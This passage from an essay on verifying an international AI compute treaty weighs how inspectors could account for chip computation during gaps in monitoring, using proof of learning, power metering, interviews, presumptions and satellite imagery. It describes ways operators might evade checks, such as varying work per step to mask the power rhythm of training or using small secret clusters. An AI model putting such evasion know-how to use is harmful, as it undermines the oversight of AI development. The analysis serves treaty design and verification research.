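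Logs can still go missing even if their hashes are held abroad. Inspectors could use the hashes to detect an altered record, but not to compel a government to hand over the original. Iran's camera recordings were under IAEA seal, but inspectors never got to use them. With the hashes, inspectors would at least know which records to demand.

The technology is also unfinished. Shavit notes that many chips already sold lack the necessary security features. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could circumvent checks built into chips, or devices attached to them, until researchers make substantial progress. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers a schematic design for a gateway that records everything entering or leaving a cluster, but the gateway would have to be running during the gap.

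### Repeating part of a declared run

Suppose the operator says that its 10,000 chips spent the 30 days training a permitted model and produces the records. Inspectors can test this without repeating the whole run. They choose pairs of weight sets saved close together in training, repeat the training steps from the earlier set and check whether the result is close to the later one. A small difference is normal because repeating the same training on the same hardware rarely gives exactly the same numbers.

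To protect the operator's secrets, the checks would run on a small cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection. No proven method exists yet. The proposed one builds on a technique called proof of learning, and other researchers have found ways to fool the original version. An operator hiding a banned run might be willing to spend more on a false history than the run itself cost, so the checks would have to make forgery very expensive.

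A successful check confirms that the declared run took place. To rule out another one, inspectors need a balance similar to the one for nuclear material:

unaccounted computation = what the chips could have done − confirmed work

It is hard to know how much computation the chips could have done. If the operator declares 40% utilisation but achieved 50%, the undeclared computation over the 30 days is 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the treaty limit. At a site with 100,000 chips, it would be 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the limit. Plants that handle bulk plutonium have a similar problem, because a modest error in measuring a large flow can hide an important amount of material. Baker and colleagues list estimating a cluster's best achievable utilisation among the open problems.

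Accounting for the chips' computation is even harder if the operator says they were serving customers. Inspectors would need records of millions of requests and a way to rerun a sample of them. Even then, the operator could have generated some of the requests itself.

### Power records

A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW, or 7,200 MWh in 30 days. If the operator says that the chips were off, a reading of almost no consumption on the electricity supplier's meter is strong evidence for that claim, as long as the site has no generators of its own. Even a monthly bill would help. Steady consumption at full power is much less informative, since many kinds of work could cause it.

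A faster meter can distinguish some of them. During training, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, usually about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that follows this rhythm as it drifts. In simulations with two meter readings a second, the method detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator did not try to hide, with false alarms in 1% of cases.

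The researchers then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Only one worked against their method: varying the amount of work per step to an extreme degree. This concealed up to 73% of five-minute observations, but metering over a full day still detected at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale tests, the variation also made training less effective, so the operator needed 93–267% more computation for the same result. If that held for large models, a run that would otherwise take 29 days on the 10,000 chips would take 56 to 106 days, too long for a 30-day gap.

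These results come from simulated power data, not a working data centre, and other machinery with a similar rhythm could set off the alarm. The method also needs the fast meter to have kept recording through the gap, because a supplier's ordinary meter records total energy but not the rhythm. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper bound on how much hidden computation a given power record allows, and total energy might be enough to calculate it. Inspectors would want this bound for the balance, but it can be far above the amount of computation that actually took place.

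### Interviews

People may remember what the machines did not record. A run on 10,000 chips needs engineers to prepare the data, repair faults and judge the results, and inspectors could question them separately about the 30 days. Interviews may also be the best chance of learning that somebody copied a model, since nothing goes missing when a model is copied.

Baker and colleagues describe interviews and whistleblower programmes as relatively simple, with precedents in other fields. Both could start with little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work. Their success depends on how many people took part in a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie. A statement that a run took place can lead inspectors to records or hardware, whereas denials, even from fifty people, are weaker evidence, particularly if the witnesses' government arranged the interviews.

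The more general lesson of *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) is that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. This is encouraging for monitoring the chips and future computation, but access granted after a gap can't replace records that weren't kept during it.

### Assuming the worst

A treaty could also settle in advance what happens when inspectors can't determine what chips did during a gap in monitoring. For example, it could treat unmonitored chips as if they had been training at full speed. For the 10,000 H100s, this would count 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP against the operator for the 30 days, and the site would exceed the treaty limit after less than 12 days without monitoring. The rule would remove much of the benefit of disabling a camera and give operators a reason to pay for spare meters and backup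 logs, though it would not recover any evidence.

In their discussion of the draft treaty, Scher and colleagues say that current remote monitoring probably has weaknesses that chip owners could exploit. Until it matures, chips would have to be either monitored continuously on site or switched off. Inspectors from a rival country can confirm that a chip has no power far more easily than they can confirm what it is computing. Switching chips off, however, means losing all the useful work they would have done.

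A strict presumption has a serious drawback when the operator did not cause the gap. A rival could sabotage a data centre's monitors to force it to close, and a state under attack would make much the same complaint as Iran. The IAEA does not treat a broken seal as proof of diversion, and there is a good case for similar restraint with AI chips. Baker and colleagues suggest a series of responses: requests for clarification, focused investigations, more intrusive checks, temporary pauses and partial penalties. It would make sense to match the severity of the response to the amount of computation that could have been done during the gap.

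A presumption cannot undo the training of a model. If inspectors thought a dangerous model probably existed, the treaty would have to cover the hardware that could run it, including very small clusters. Barnett considers this far harder than preventing the training. These rules have not been put into practice. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Chinese and Western researchers, say in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take further research and testing.

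### Large clusters are visible

Large data centres are hard to hide, which limits what anyone could do with missing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellite images reveal most sites above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100s, largely because of their cooling equipment. In the one test they rely on, a computer program recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all those below it. At 1,000 chips, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or hotel, and a hundred chips fit in a shipping container.

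So the 24,000 chips missing after two years would probably attract attention if they were all in one building, unless the owner took care to conceal them, but they might not if they were spread across 24 buildings. Training one model across several sites is less convenient because the chips have to exchange results over slower connections, but companies are improving the methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that a violator could instead do forbidden research on small secret clusters and then use large monitored ones for training.

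Visibility is no help at all with the original 30-day gap. Everyone knew where that data centre was.

### Chips age

Missing chips matter less as new ones are added. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, a fixed stock of hidden chips falls to 38% of its original share of world capacity after one year and 15% after two. Some of the chips would also fail, and a smuggler can't easily send them back to Nvidia for repair.

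This is reassuring if the worry is that a cheat will overtake others who continue at full speed. It is much less reassuring under a treaty that stops the others, because the old chips still do the same number of operations and each operation achieves more as methods improve. Twelve thousand H100s can do 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP in three months. If methods improve threefold a year, two years later the same chips could match in three months what would originally have taken 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

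### Short gaps may be tolerable

A limit on computation allows some tolerance for gaps in monitoring. In one week, the 10,000 H100s could do 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the limit, so a whole banned run couldn't fit in a one-week gap. After such a gap, inspectors could reasonably just restart the cameras and recount a sample of the chips. But 100,000 chips could reach the limit in less than three days.

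Gaps also add up, because a developer can save a model's weights, stop, and resume when monitoring fails again. Five separate weeks without monitoring are enough at the smaller site. An operator could also use a gap at one site to continue a training run started at another. Inspectors would therefore need to keep a running total for each operator, and perhaps for each country, rather than judge each failure alone.

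This tolerance for gaps does not extend to copying a model. If the weights can be sent out in 13 minutes, a gap that allows only negligible computation may still be too long.

### Computation is an imperfect guide to capability

Critics of computation limits can cite OpenAI's GPT-5, which used less training computation than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. An analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* attributes this to OpenAI putting more effort into the later stages of training, on a smaller model. Those stages can add a great deal of capability for relatively little computation. The MIRI draft's separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of an existing model is meant to account for this. The 10,000 H100s would reach that limit in about seven hours.

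The criticism is right that inspectors cannot tell from a number of FLOP what the computation produced. If they established that 2 × 10^25 FLOP were unaccounted for, they would not know whether the computation had gone into a dangerous model, a mediocre one or a failed run that somebody deleted. Limits would also need regular revision as training methods improved, so a gap that was harmless under this year's limit might count as serious under next year's.

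A treaty that monitored capability instead of chips could miss a model trained during a gap, because inspectors can test only the models they have and the developer would not offer that one for testing. Large amounts of chips and electricity are at least hard to hide. For declared models, capability tests would be better evidence, and the treaty could require them regardless of the size of the training run.
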